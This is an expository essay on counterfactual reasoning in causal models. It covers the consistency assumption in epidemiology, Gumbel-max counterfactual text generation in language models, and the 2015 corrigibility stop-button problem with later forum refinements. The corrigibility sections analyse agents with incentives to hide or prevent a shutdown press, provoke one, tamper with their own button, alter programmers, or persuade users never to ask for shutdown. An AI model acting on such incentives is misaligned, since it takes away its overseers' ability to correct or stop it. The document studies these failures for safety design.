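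Defenders of the principle appeal to sentences about what would still have happened. Suppose someone tosses a coin and it lands heads, while in another city a guard may or may not have sneezed. It is natural to say that whether or not the guard had sneezed, someone would still have tossed the coin and it would still have landed heads. Cautious monotonicity (the logicians' name for composition) then implies that if the guard had sneezed and someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads, and that the same is true if he had not sneezed. These two cases cover every way in which someone could have tossed the coin, so if someone had tossed it, it would have landed heads.

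A critic can reply that one of the two starting conditionals already has a true antecedent and a true consequent, so the argument assumes its conclusion. But the critic then has to explain why we readily accept "if the guard had sneezed, the coin would still have landed heads" when he did not sneeze, but should reject it when he did. A critic can also question the logic. *Walters on Conjunction Conditionalization* (2011) presents counterexamples to two widely accepted principles used in an earlier argument for the same conclusion.

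A structural causal model settles these cases by definition. Vandenburgh replaces the cannon's 95 percent chance of going off with a background factor that prevents the explosion in 5 percent of cases. If the cannon went off, this factor was absent, and it remains absent in the counterfactual. Stern notes that it is less clear how to treat models whose equations are themselves chancy. As the Lima example shows, a counterfactual that is true because both of its parts are true is not evidence of a causal connection. To find one, we have to set the variable to a value it does not have.

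### Setting a person's weight

As with the hospital's tablets and infusions, the way someone sets a variable may have effects of its own. Epidemiologists have argued about this mainly in the case of body weight. Miguel Hernán and Sarah Taubman claimed that observational studies of obesity and mortality violate consistency. Such studies do not specify how people's weight would change, and two ways of reaching the same body mass index may lead to different mortality.

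Suppose that 100 of 1,000 overweight people would die within ten years if their weight stayed the same, and that a normal weight would by itself prevent 20 of these deaths. Suppose also that exercise would prevent another 10 by making people fitter, surgery would cause 5 deaths, and a wasting illness would cause 320.

| How they reach a normal weight | Effect of the weight | Other effects | Deaths in ten years |
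|---|---|---|---|
| Diet and exercise | −20 | −10 | 70 |
| Surgery | −20 | +5 | 85 |
| Wasting illness | −20 | +320 | 400 |

"The number of deaths if everyone had a normal weight" could therefore be 70, 85 or 400. *Causal Inference* divides consistency into two steps, defining the counterfactual outcome and linking it to data. This ambiguity is already a problem in the first step, and the second is also difficult. If nine tenths of the people in the records who lost weight did so through diet and exercise, and the rest through illness, their death rate would be 0.9 × 70 + 0.1 × 400 = 103 per 1,000. Losing weight would appear slightly harmful, although both diet and surgery save lives.

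Pearl thinks this objection confuses a variable with the ways of changing it. He had already defended consistency as a theorem against Cole, Frangakis and VanderWeele in *On the Consistency Rule in Causal Inference*, and in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* he defends setting obesity itself to a value. A 2015 post on his blog, Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice, likewise argues that side effects of interventions do not show that obesity has no effects of its own. In the example, setting weight to "normal" while leaving all the other equations alone gives 80 deaths. Pearl's approach would also treat illness as a common cause of low weight and death, which researchers should adjust for as they would for the severity of a disease.

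Pearl's figure of 80 is well defined, but none of the three methods produces it. A health minister who has to choose between diet and surgery needs the 70 and the 85. She could still use the 80 to predict the result of a new method once she knew that method's side effects. But to get the 80 from the records, researchers would first have to separate the effects of weight from those of diet, surgery and illness.

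Requiring researchers to name an intervention does not fully solve the problem either. Broadbent, Vandenbroucke and Pearce (2016), in *Authors’ Reply to*, object that advocates of this requirement leave it unclear what counts as an intervention. "Diet and exercise", for example, could mean running or swimming, for a month or for years. *Estimating the causal effects of income on health* finds a strong case that no exposure in epidemiology strictly meets the assumption, and leaves researchers to decide which variations matter. Under the workable standard in *Toward New Directions in Human Biology*, differences in the form of an exposure are harmless if they do not meaningfully change its effect. If running and swimming both lead to about 70 deaths, a study can treat them as the same.

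The method can matter even for people who already have the desired value. If a health service put everyone on a programme of diet and exercise, people of normal weight might keep the same weight but become fitter.

The no-op rule therefore guarantees only that the values in the present case stay the same. Once we replace the equation for X, X no longer responds to its former causes, so setting one of those causes later may have a different result than it would have in the original model. Any real procedure for setting X to x may also change other variables.

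## A language model's text: the same random draws or fresh ones

In the firing squad example, the captain's decision determines everything that follows. When later events also depend on chance, anyone who sets a variable has to decide whether to keep the original chance outcomes or draw new ones. Text generation is a good example because the program that draws the random numbers can save and reuse them.

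A language model takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word. (Strictly, it works with tokens, which are words or parts of words.) A program called a sampler picks one word at random according to these probabilities and appends it to the text, and the model then computes probabilities for the next word. In a structural causal model of this process, each word depends on the text before it and on a background factor, the sampler's random draw.

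### Gumbel-max sampling

Different methods of turning random draws into a word can give the same probabilities. One is the Gumbel-max method. For each candidate word, the sampler draws a number u between 0 and 1 and converts it to g = −ln(−ln u), which follows a Gumbel distribution. It then adds g to the natural logarithm of the word's probability and picks the word with the largest total.

Suppose a story begins "The captain steered for the" and only three words can come next:

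| Word | Probability | Log-probability | u | g | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| island | 0.5 | −0.693 | 0.40 | 0.087 | −0.606 |
| harbour | 0.3 | −1.204 | 0.70 | 1.031 | −0.173 |
| storm | 0.2 | −1.609 | 0.30 | −0.186 | −1.795 |

The sampler picks "harbour" because that word had a lucky draw. Over many draws, it picks each word about as often as the word's probability, p, predicts. This is because the word with the largest total also has the smallest value of −ln(u)/p, which behaves like the time until an alarm clock rings. A clock with p = 0.5 rings at an average rate of 0.5 per unit of time. The three clocks' rates add up to 1, so that clock rings first half the time.

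The method is decades old. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, turned it into a causal model by treating the g's as background factors that stay fixed when something else changes. Suppose changing "captain" to "pirate" makes the probabilities 0.7 for "island", 0.2 for "harbour" and 0.1 for "storm". With the old g's, the totals are about −0.27, −0.58 and −2.49. "Island" has the largest total, so it would have been the next word if the story had been about a pirate.

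### Replacing a word by itself

Now suppose we replace "captain" with "captain". The next word has the same probabilities as before, and if the sampler also reuses the old g's, it picks "harbour" again. The text so far is then unchanged, so the no-op rule applies to each following word in turn, and the rest of the story stays the same.

With fresh draws, "harbour" comes up again with probability 0.3. Even predictable text is likely to diverge soon. If each of the next ten words has probability 0.8, all ten recur with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. The no-op rule doesn't apply because the random draws are made again, as when the student retakes a test.

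With the text before the changed word held fixed, keeping the random draws corresponds to counterfactual setting, and redrawing them corresponds to ordinary setting. Unlike in the barometer example, observing a word and setting it give the same probabilities for the words that follow. This is because everything that made the word likely is in the preceding text, which the later words also depend on, and the draw that selected the word has no further effect. The only difference left to examine in text generation is therefore whether the draws are kept or redrawn.

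Over thousands of stories the difference disappears, because setting a variable in the ordinary way gives the average of the counterfactual results. The old draws matter for working out how this particular story would have ended. They also matter if an agent's incentives depend on what it averages over, as in the 2015 shutdown model discussed later.

### Captain Lyra and Captain Maeve

Samplers do not normally keep their draws. *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) describes one that can reuse them. Storing a g for every word in the vocabulary at every step would take a lot of memory, so the sampler saves the state of the random number generator at each step and regenerates the g's when it needs them. Restarting the generator from the same seed would not be enough, because once part of the old answer becomes part of the input,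 the draw originally used for the first word of the story would go to a word in the middle.

In their main illustration, Llama 3 8B-Instruct generated a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a legendary island, reaches for its gold and loses everything. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and regenerated the rest. With fresh draws, the story diverged after a few words, and Maeve met a sea goddess. With the original draws, the next sentence and the start of the one after stayed the same, but then Maeve wished for her lost love and got him back. Deleting "trusty" from the description of the ship changed only the last few words of the story, while renaming the ship introduced a rival captain who defeated Lyra.

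Changing a name in the story slightly changes the probabilities of all later words, even if the name should hardly matter to the plot. Once one of those words comes out differently, the model generates the rest from a different text. Keeping the same random draws therefore guarantees a similar story only if the change leaves the probabilities exactly as they were.

In a larger test, Chatzi and colleagues had Llama and a second model, Ministral-8B-Instruct, answer 2,000 questions from a collection of real chatbot conversations. They made two altered texts from each answer, one with a random word replaced in the first half and one with a random word replaced in the second, which gave 4,000 per model. They regenerated everything after the replaced word with the old draws and with fresh ones, and measured the edit distance to the original answer. This is the number of insertions, deletions and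 substitutions needed to turn one text into the other, relative to length. For both models, the old draws gave texts closer to the original, including when the sampler considered only the most probable words, as many samplers do in practice.

The researchers also looked for bias by having the models generate census records of fictional people, 114 usable ones from Llama and 158 from Ministral. They then changed a person's sex or race and regenerated the rest of the record with the same random draws. Llama's men and women had identical median incomes. Yet if their sex had been different, most of the men would have had the same income or a lower one, and most of the women the same income or a higher one.

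Enough fresh draws would also show the average effect of changing everyone's sex. But the number of people who would have earned less, like the number of patients the drug would have harmed, depends on assumptions about chance that the probabilities don't determine.

### Recovering the draws behind a finished text

Most existing texts have no saved draws. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*, showed how to infer them, which is the abduction step of Pearl's recipe. Suppose we know only that the sampler picked "harbour". We first draw the winning total, which is easy because its size is independent of which word wins. *TACC* (2026) also uses this property for counterfactuals about categorical outcomes. We then draw totals for the other two words from Gumbel distributions cut off at the winning total, and subtract each word's log-probability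 from its total to get its g.

Many sets of g's fit, so the answer is now a probability. With "captain" unchanged, every set gives "harbour" again. With "pirate", about 65 percent of the sets give "harbour" and 35 percent give "island".

Ravfogel and colleagues used this to study changes to the model instead of the text. One method they tested, MEMIT, edits a single fact stored in a model's weights, such as changing the Louvre's location from Paris to Rome. Others steer the model's internal activations towards honesty or a different gender, or train it to follow instructions. They had the original model continue the first five words of random Wikipedia sentences, collecting 500 sentences for each pair of models. They then inferred the random draws behind those sentences and ran the altered model with the same draws.

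The no-op rule provides the control in this experiment. With the same random draws, an unaltered model would return each sentence exactly, so any difference must come from the alteration. Fresh draws would remove this control, because even the unaltered model would usually produce a different sentence. MEMIT changed the sentences least, but the edit distance was still 10 to 15 percent, and hardly any of the sentences can have been related to the Louvre. After instruction training, a sentence about an Egyptian weightlifter described a squash player instead.

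They also collected 75 sentences in which the original model had placed the Louvre in Paris. Of the edited model's counterfactual versions, 54.6 percent placed it in Rome and 45.4 percent still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too, and in one sentence the museum's founder went from a Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian and its founding moved back two centuries. The 45.4 percent probably overstates how often the edited model would name Paris with fresh draws, because sentences that mention Paris tend to be ones in which the random draws favored "Paris", and the replay reuses those draws.

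### Different noise models for the same probabilities

A sampler could also divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per word, each as long as the word's probability. It then draws one random number between 0 and 1 and picks the word whose segment contains it. This method, called inverse transform sampling, produces each word with the same probability as the Gumbel-max method does. The order of the segments doesn't affect these probabilities.

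It does matter for counterfactuals. The table shows what would have followed, given that the sampler in fact picked "harbour":

| | Word unchanged: "harbour" | "Pirate": "island" | "Pirate": "harbour" | "Pirate": "storm" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0 |
| Line: island, harbour, storm | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Line: island, storm, harbour | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Fresh draws | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

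In the second row, for instance, "harbour" originally covers the line from 0.5 to 0.8. The change to "pirate" extends "island" to 0.7, so two thirds of the numbers that used to give "harbour" now give "island".

The first three rows agree as long as nothing changes, because inferring the noise means keeping only the draws that produce the observed word from the observed probabilities. Running those draws again with the same probabilities must produce the same word. Each noise model separately specifies what the same draws would produce from different probabilities. As with the two models of the drug, we can use data to check only the totals, which are the same across the noise models. In the Gumbel-max model, for example, every "island" stays an "island" after the change to "pirate", while 35 percent of the "harbours" and 47 percent of the "storms" become islands. The total is 0.5 + 0.3 ×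 0.35 + 0.2 × 0.47, or about 0.7, which matches the probability of "island" after the change.

Oberst and Sontag give a starker example with four categories, in which one order of the segments makes the third category certain and another makes the fourth certain. They wanted to know whether simulated sepsis patients who died would have survived under a different treatment policy. The answer for a given patient should not depend on the order in which a programmer listed the possible outcomes.

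They therefore propose a requirement called counterfactual stability. One outcome may change to another only if the intervention multiplies the other's probability by a larger factor. The change to "pirate" multiplies the probability of "storm" by 1/2 and that of "harbour" by 2/3, so "harbour" should never become "storm", but it does in the third row. Gumbel-max always meets this requirement. When Chatzi and colleagues tried inverse transform sampling, the regenerated texts were closer to the originals than with fresh draws, but less close than with Gumbel-max.

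Counterfactual stability doesn't single out one noise model, however. Lorberbom and Maddison (2021), in *Learning Generalized Gumbel-max Causal Mechanisms*, describe a family of alternatives and suggest choosing the one that gives the least variable estimates of a treatment's effect. Ravfogel and colleagues defend Gumbel-max with a uniqueness result. Suppose a sampler scores each of three or more words by its log-probability, adds independent noise from one common distribution to each score, and picks the word with the largest total. Then only Gumbel noise gives the right probabilities. But this result applies only to samplers that add noise to scores, which inverse transform sampling does not do.

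For text from a language model, which noise model is correct can be a factual question, because the sampler is a program and someone can look up how it turns random numbers into words. If it uses inverse transform sampling, a Gumbel-max counterfactual describes a different program. For a patient there is no such program, so the noise model remains an assumption.

### Keeping only some of the randomness

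Recent work has moved away from strict replay. In *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents*, Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) object that replaying words can lose their meaning. In their example, an agent in a text game meets a bear and chooses option 2, which is to hide. If the bear is changed to a lion, replay tends to produce "2" again, but option 2 is now to face the animal. They therefore infer the noise from the meaning of the choice, such as whether it was cautious, then look for an action with a suitable meaning in the new situation. They report that this gave more consistent results than word-by-word replay on a choice-based game, short biographies and Reddit comments.

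The drawback is that the no-op rule no longer holds for actions. Running away from the bear would also have been cautious, so even with the same bear in the same wood, their method may return "run" where the agent actually hid. They prove that the average over all noise still equals the result of an ordinary intervention. The method seems a good choice for the lion example, but it would be a bad one for an experiment like that of Ravfogel and colleagues, where an unaltered model has to return the same sentence.

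In *Gumbel Machine*, McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues (2026) use replay to improve students' writing while keeping it recognisable. They infer the draws that would have led a language model to produce a student's text, ask the model for a version that deserves a different score, and reuse the draws multiplied by a small factor (0.1 for summaries, 0.05 for essays). The no-op rule fails here too. With the numbers from the first table and a factor of 0.1, "island" totals −0.68 and "harbour" −1.10, so the word changes even though the text before it has not.

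The method has mixed results in controlling similarity. Adding the draws to an already trained model raised the essays' similarity to the originals from 0.22 to 0.48 on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered a measure of how well they matched the requested score from 0.61 to 0.40. For summaries, both changes were small. Four teachers compared summaries rewritten with the replayed draws to summaries produced with a simple instruction to edit as little as possible. When they saw a difference in similarity, they judged the replayed version closer to the original 62 percent of the time, but overall they did not find it more useful. McNichols and colleagues acknowledge that Gumbel-max is a modelling choice and that students plan and revise rather than writing one word after another. The inferred draws belong to a language model that stands in for the student, so they cannot show what the student would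 have written.

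## The 2015 shutdown model: conditioning on the button and setting it

A designer who gives an agent one utility function for normal operation and another for shutdown has to combine the two. In *Corrigibility*, Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Armstrong (2015) looked for a way to combine them so that the agent neither resists a press of its stop button nor tries to cause one. They called an agent "corrigible" if it tolerates or assists outside correction. They used the stop button as the simplest example of the problem of making agents corrigible, and did not expect real agents to have one.

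### The model and its five requirements

The model has three steps:

1. The agent chooses a first action, a1.
2. People press the button or leave it alone. The agent makes an observation, o, which includes whether they pressed it.
3. The agent chooses a final action, a2, such as shutting down or carrying on.

The agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, and when it chooses a1 it foresees how it will choose a2. The utility function for normal operation, U_N, is the programmers' first attempt to write down their own goals. It may contain mistakes, which is why they want a button. The other function, U_S, rewards shutting down. The problem is to build a single utility function U out of these two that meets five requirements:

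- If someone presses the button, the agent has an incentive to shut down.
- The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
- The agent has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
- If the agent builds other agents, it has an incentive to make them obey shutdown commands too.
- Otherwise, the agent maximises U_N.

Soares and colleagues reject the alternative of penalising the agent for deceiving people or blocking the button, because the agent would still gain from influencing whether the button is pressed. It would therefore search for methods that the penalty's wording misses. They want an agent with no reason to search for such methods.

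The simplest combination uses U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, and people press the button half the time. For a cost of 1, the agent can hide the button, which lowers the probability of a press to 0.1, or provoke people, which raises it to 0.9. These invented numbers give the following expected utilities:

| Utility of shutting down | Do neither | Hide the button | Provoke a press |
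|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 8.1 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

Soares and colleagues prove in general that a low enough value for shutdown makes the agent prefer hiding the button, and a high enough value makes it prefer provoking a press. At 10, shutting down is worth as much as carrying on, and the agent leaves people alone. But a fixed value stops being right when the agent's prospects change. If the agent wins a lottery and can now expect 100 from normal operation, shutting down for 10 is again worth less than carrying on.

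### The correction term

The paper therefore adds a correction that changes with the agent's prospects, a variation on Armstrong's technique of utility indifference. If nobody presses the button, U equals U_N. If somebody does, U equals U_S + f(a1), where

- f(a1) = E[U_N | not pressed; a1] − E[U_S | pressed; a1].

Here E[ · | · ; a1] is the conditional expected value given that the agent has taken action a1. The first term compensates the agent for the normal operation it misses by shutting down, and the second subtracts what it expected to gain from shutting down.

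The term f is the same for every final action, so it doesn't affect which of them is best. After a press, the agent therefore chooses the action that maximises U_S, and f can be calculated from that choice. So the definition isn't circular, even though f depends on how the agent will act after a press, which depends on U, which contains f. The same argument proves that the agent shuts down when someone presses the button.

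To find what the agent maximises when it chooses its first action, let V stand for E[U_N | not pressed; a1].

- If nobody presses, the expected value of U is V.
- If somebody presses, it is E[U_S | pressed; a1] + f(a1). The two U_S terms cancel, which leaves V.
- The overall expectation is P(not pressed) × V + P(pressed) × V = V.

The probability of a press no longer affects the score. In the example with the hidden button, doing neither now scores 10, while hiding the button and provoking a press each score 9, however much they change the chance of a press. The agent therefore won't accept a lower score to change that chance.

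But the score V covers only the cases in which nobody presses the button, so before it makes its observation, the agent acts exactly like one that maximises U_N and is certain that nobody will press. It therefore won't give up any U_N, however little, to make sure that the machines it builds can be shut down. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, call this "effective disbelief". They compare it to an agent that receives the same fixed reward whenever a coin lands heads. Its bets matter only if the coin lands tails, so it will bet on tails at any odds, like someone who thinks heads is impossible.

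Such an agent makes bad bets, but Armstrong and O'Rourke restrict the method to "unriggable" events, whose probability the agent cannot affect. A button press is riggable if the agent can build a machine that presses the button.

### A coin and a mechanical arm

In the paper's example, the agent observes a coin toss as well as the button. U_N assigns 10 to heads and 0 to tails. The agent can watch, or it can build a tiny arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The arm does not affect the coin.

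If the agent watches, the button's state carries no information about the coin, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If it builds the arm, the button stays unpressed only when the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent therefore builds the arm.

The extra 5 comes from the correction term. Suppose shutting down is worth 0 in itself, so f is 10 with the arm in place. If the coin lands heads, the agent carries on and gets 10. If it lands tails, the arm presses the button and the agent gets 0 + 10. This added 10 is meant to compensate the agent for missing normal operation, but normal operation would have been worth nothing after tails.

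Soares and colleagues compare this to a criticism of evidential decision theory by David Lewis, who said it recommended "an irrational policy of managing the news". Cheryl manages the news when she avoids bananas because eating one would be a sign that a migraine is coming. The comparison is only partly right, because the agent with the arm doesn't treat its own action as evidence of anything. It correctly predicts what the arm will do, and it knows that the arm can't affect the coin. A strict causal decision theorist with the same utility function U would build the arm too. The trouble comes from the conditioning inside the utility function, in the term E[U_N | not pressed].

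The agent's behaviour becomes stranger as the good outcome becomes less likely. Suppose the agent holds a lottery ticket worth 10 with probability 0.01 and otherwise nothing. Holding the ticket scores 0.1, but holding it and arranging for the button to be pressed whenever the ticket loses scores 10, the same as a certain win. An agent that can't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive after every bad outcome, so that people press the button for it.

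The agent can also have an incentive to prevent a press. If an arm already presses the button on heads, the button stays unpressed only on tails and the agent's score is 0. Removing the arm raises the score to 5, so the agent removes it. Similarly, if an outcome that the flawed U_N rates highly would alarm the programmers into pressing the button, the agent has an incentive to change the programmers. The utility function therefore fails the requirements about preventing and causing a press, although the agent is indifferent to the probability of a press as such.

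### Setting the button to "not pressed"

An agent that ranked its first actions by E[U_N | do(not pressed); a1] would have no reason to build the arm. Setting the button to "not pressed" overrides the arm but leaves the coin as it was. We can calculate the result in the same way as for the hospital:

- In the half of cases with heads, the button would have stayed unpressed anyway. By the no-op rule, U_N keeps its actual value, 10.
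- In the half with tails, the arm would have pressed the button. With the button held at "not pressed", the agent carries on, and U_N is 0.

The average is 5, the same as for watching. For the treated and untreated patients, the difference between observing and setting could not exceed the share of patients whose treatment had to be changed. For utilities between 0 and 10, the corresponding limit is ten times the probability of a press, or 5 with the arm in place. The difference between 10 and 5 reaches this limit because the arm sorts the outcomes perfectly. If people rarely pressed the button and the agent left that probability alone, its score would be nearly the same whether the button was observed or set.

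Setting also avoids the division by zero that affected Huber's formula. Soares and colleagues define their conditional probabilities as ratios, so if nobody would ever press the button after some action, E[U_S | pressed] is undefined for that action. This matters little, since the agent would never need the value. The problem is more serious if an action makes a press certain, because E[U_N | not pressed], which is the agent's whole score for the action, is then undefined. If the action leaves a one-in-a-billion chance of no press, the score is defined but depends entirely on what happens in that rare case. Replacing the button's equation with "not pressed" gives a definite answer in all these cases.

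Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, add a full-support condition to utility indifference so that the conditional quantities it uses are defined. Their definition of obedience also depends on the difference between setting a variable and observing it. Let H = 0 mean that a person asks the system to shut down, and S = 0 that it shuts down. An obedient system satisfies P(S=0 | do(H=0)) = 1, which means that it would shut down if asked, whether or not anyone asks. A weaker condition, obedience "on distribution", requires only that P(S≠0, H=0) = 0, which means that the system shuts down whenever a person does ask.

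Carey and Everitt's running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking, which might open a new window when a user tells it to stop. If this chatbot persuaded all its users never to tell it to stop, it would be obedient on distribution, because there would be no request to disobey, but it would still fail the stronger condition. Any system that meets the stronger condition also meets the weaker one because of the no-op rule. If a person has in fact asked for a shutdown, setting the request to "shut down" changes nothing, so a system that shuts down under that intervention also shuts down without it. Carey and Everitt use the rule this way, calling it consistency, to prove that their safest kind of agent benefits its user.

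Carey and Everitt credit Taylor with a 2016 method, "causal indifference", that sets the instruction instead of conditioning on it. They say it removes the incentive to influence the instruction, as utility indifference does, and also gives the agent a reason to prepare for being told to stop. But it gives the agent no reason to keep people properly informed, because the calculation supplies the instruction, and so the agent's score doesn't depend on whether people know enough to give the right one.

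Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a different approach, in which the calculation changes the agent's policy and the event the agent might influence follows from that policy. In their example, a robot at the door of a concert hall is meant to give wristbands to guests old enough to drink, and later sells drinks at the bar. Half the guests are adults, and a guest looks the right age two thirds of the time. The robot gains 1 for each drink it serves to someone with a wristband and loses 1 for each drink it serves to someone without. It also loses 1 whenever it asks for identification, and whenever a human inspector, who checks one guest in a hundred, finds a mistake. For a guest who looks too young, refusing a wristband is worth 0 to the robot and giving one is worth about 0.99, so the robot gives everyone a wristband.

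The remedy is to reward the robot based on whether the guest would have a wristband if the robot had always checked identification. The answer depends only on the guest's age, which the robot cannot change, so it gives wristbands and drinks only to guests it believes to be adults. For the arm, the corresponding question would be whether someone would have pressed the button if the agent had only watched. But a stop button scored this way would be of limited use, because someone who pressed it in response to what the agent had just done would not affect the score. Armstrong and O'Rourke say that the method is unsuitable if people are supposed to control the agent in the actual world rather than in a counterfactual one.

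### The two-branch formula

Near the end of their paper, Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might stop the agent from managing the news, but they leave the details to future work. Some of that work began before the paper's workshop in January 2015. MIRI announced the paper's release on 18 October 2014 in *New paper* (2014). Two days later Nate Soares, posting as So8res (2014), presented it on the forum LessWrong in *Introducing Corrigibility (an FAI research subfield)*.

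A commenter called Karl proposed that after a press the agent should be credited with the best result it could still have achieved under U_N, given what it had actually observed. Another, lackofcheese, extended the idea to both utility functions. In its simplest form, with b standing for any final action the agent could have taken, this gives:

- If not pressed: U_N(a1, o, a2) + the largest value of U_S(a1, o, b)
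- If pressed: U_S(a1, o, a2) + the largest value of U_N(a1, o, b)

So8res welcomed the proposal and offered what he regarded as a cleaner way to write it:

- If not pressed: U_N + E[U_S | do(pressed)]
- If pressed: U_S + E[U_N | do(not pressed)]

A comment on a later LessWrong post, *a shutdown problem proposal*, quotes this formula as the version of the paper's attempt that sets the button.

The formula's structure follows from the no-op rule. It uses the value U_N would have with the button set to "not pressed" and the value U_S would have with it set to "pressed". If nobody pressed the button, setting it to "not pressed" changes nothing, so U_N has its actual value and only U_S is counterfactual. If somebody did press it, only U_N is counterfactual. Each branch of the formula therefore adds the actual utility for the button's actual state to a counterfactual utility for the other state.

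If the imagined part kept the background factors of the actual case, both branches would equal the same sum of two counterfactual utilities. Pressing the button would then never change the agent's total, however the coin landed. The average of this sum over all cases is E[U_N | do(not pressed)] + E[U_S | do(pressed)].

But the formula's result depends on what its expectation averages over. So8res later wrote the formula out in full and explained how to compute it. He splits the observation into p, the state of the button, and r, the rest. (His condition for the first branch mentions r where he must have meant p.) One takes the agent's model of the world from before the observation, with the first action already chosen, sets p, and averages over r. In the example with the arm, r is the coin, so the imagined term is computed as if the coin hadn't landed yet.

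Neither So8res nor the other commenters apply this formula to the coin, but the calculation is short. We assume that shutting down is worth a constant amount and that nothing except the arm presses the button. We can leave out the constant because it adds the same amount to every score.

- If the agent watches, it gets 10 on heads and 0 on tails, or 5 on average.
- If it builds the arm and the coin lands heads, the button stays unpressed and the agent gets 10.
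- If it builds the arm and the coin lands tails, the arm presses the button. The agent gets E[U_N | do(not pressed)], which averages over both sides of the coin and is therefore 5.

The arm scores 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5, so the agent still builds it. If the coin stays on tails in the imagined term, that term is 0, the arm scores 5, and the agent has no reason to build it.

| What the agent maximises | Watch | Build the arm |
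|---|---|---|
| U_N, conditioning on "not pressed" (the 2015 paper) | 5 | 10 |
| U_N, setting the button to "not pressed" | 5 | 5 |
| Two-branch formula, averaging over the coin | 5 | 7.5 |
| Two-branch formula, keeping the actual coin | 5 | 5 |

Computed the way So8res describes, the formula therefore only halves the advantage of the arm. A press lets the agent exchange its actual result for an average one, which helps whenever the actual result is below average. The gain equals the probability of a press times how far the pressed cases fall below the average, here 0.5 × (5 − 0) = 2.5.

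The formula uses ordinary setting where it should use a counterfactual. Its second branch applies only after a press, but the average in that branch includes cases in which no press would have occurred. It would be a similar mistake to judge the drug's effect on the treated patients using the recovery rate without the drug among all patients (45 percent) instead of among the treated (30 percent). The agent's designers don't necessarily need to know how the coin landed. Averaging over only the cases in which the arm presses the button would also give 0, since the coin landed tails in all of them.

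The remaining incentive is much weaker than in the paper's version if good outcomes are rare. With the lottery ticket, pressing the button after every loss scores 0.01 × 10 + 0.99 × 0.1, or about 0.2, compared with 0.1 for just holding the ticket. The same policy scored 10 under the 2015 formula. As long as U_N is never negative, managing the news in this way can at most double the score, but that still gives the agent a reason to tamper with its stop button, which the designers did not want.

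The version by lackofcheese, which So8res was trying to tidy up, passes the test. It evaluates U_N at the actual observation, so it credits the agent with 0 after tails and a press, and the arm scores 5. Its other weakness is that the observation it holds fixed includes the press. Suppose pressing the button sets off an alarm that lowers U_N by 2. The credit after tails is then −2, the arm scores 4, and the agent has a small incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button. Setting the button to "not pressed" while keeping the coin's result also removes the alarm, so the agent stays indifferent.

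So8res expected problems and wrote that he and his colleagues were "not too confident in it yet", since they had also taken a while to notice that the original formula rewarded managing the news. He and lackofcheese discussed several specific problems. U_N and U_S need a common scale, and doubling U_S has the same effect as doubling the odds the agent assigns to a press. With more than three steps, the formula probably needs a correction term for every possible history. The formula also uses one particular agent's expectations, so a second agent that maximised the same function might exploit the first agent's mistaken predictions.

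### Promises about a button state that never occurs

Armstrong raised the most damaging objection in the thread and attributed the idea to Benja Fallenstein. An agent that cares about an imagined state of the button will also care about promises that apply only in that state.

Suppose someone will press the button, and U_N will be 0 unless the agent accepts an offer. A stranger asks the agent to give up 1 unit of U_N now, and promises 2 units in return if the button is not pressed. After the press, the agent's utility is U_S + E[U_N | do(not pressed)]. The second term is 0 if the agent refuses and −1 + 2 = 1 if it accepts. So the agent accepts, loses 1 unit, and gets nothing back, because the button is pressed. The stranger can repeat the offer without ever having to give the agent the 2 units.

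Keeping the actual background factors doesn't help here, because the imagined payment depends only on the button and is the same whether or not one averages over the coin. The version by lackofcheese would refuse this offer, because it keeps the press in the observation and the promised payment would not be due. But it would accept an offer of 2 units for carrying on after the press, because it imagines itself carrying on, even though it then shuts down.

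In his reply, So8res pointed out that the result depends on what the calculation sets. Suppose r includes everything the agent can see, including people's hands on the button, and p is only a separate entry in the agent's calculation, with the value "pressed" or "not pressed". Setting p to "not pressed" then leaves the hands where they are. If the stranger promises to pay provided *people* don't press the button, the agent can see that they press it even in the imagined case, so accepting is worth −1 and the agent refuses. If the stranger instead promises to pay provided *p* is "not pressed", the agent expects the 2 units and accepts.

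A stranger can promise the agent a payment that depends on p, an entry in the agent's calculation, and never have to pay, because p is in fact "pressed". He needs only to convince the agent that he could find out what p is and would keep his word. So8res conceded this: "Yep, it's blackmailable." The obvious repair was to make the agent act as if nothing else in the world could depend on p, so that it would not believe such promises. So8res thought this would be very difficult to set up and called it "horribly hacky".

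## A hidden die: a rare real event in place of a counterfactual

The stranger in the last example never has to pay the agent, because his promise depends on a state of the button that never occurs. If that state sometimes occurred, he would sometimes have to pay. Jessica Taylor, whom Carey and Everitt credit with causal indifference, describes such an arrangement in a forum post, *Two problems with causal counterfactual utility indifference*. On rare occasions, a mechanism actually sets the button without the agent's knowledge.

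### The die and the utility function

A hidden three-sided die determines what controls the button:

- With a small probability ε, the mechanism blocks the button, which stays up even if someone pushes it.
- With the same probability ε, the mechanism presses the button.
- Otherwise, the button goes down if someone pushes it and stays up if nobody does.

The agent can see whether the button is down, but not how the die landed, and it cannot influence the die. Its utility is q × U_N if the mechanism blocks the button, (1 − q) × U_S if the mechanism presses it, and 0 otherwise. The designers choose q, a number between 0 and 1.

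The two kinds of case that count each have probability ε, so the agent's expected utility is

- ε × (q × E[U_N | mechanism blocks] + (1 − q) × E[U_S | mechanism presses]).

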